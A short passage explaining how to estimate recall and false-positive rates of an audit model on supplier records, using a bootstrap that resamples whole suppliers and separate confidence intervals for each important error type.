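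Records from the same supplier resemble one another, so confidence intervals calculated as if the records were independent are too narrow. The operator can instead draw whole suppliers at random, with replacement, recalculate recall and the false-positive rate, and repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each measure is its confidence interval. Abbasi and colleagues did the same with groups of runs that shared a task.

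Each important kind of error needs its own recall and confidence interval, or the easy errors will dominate the average. If the test includes 20 wrong bank accounts from unrelated suppliers and the audit model catches 18, the estimated recall is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from 68% to 99%.
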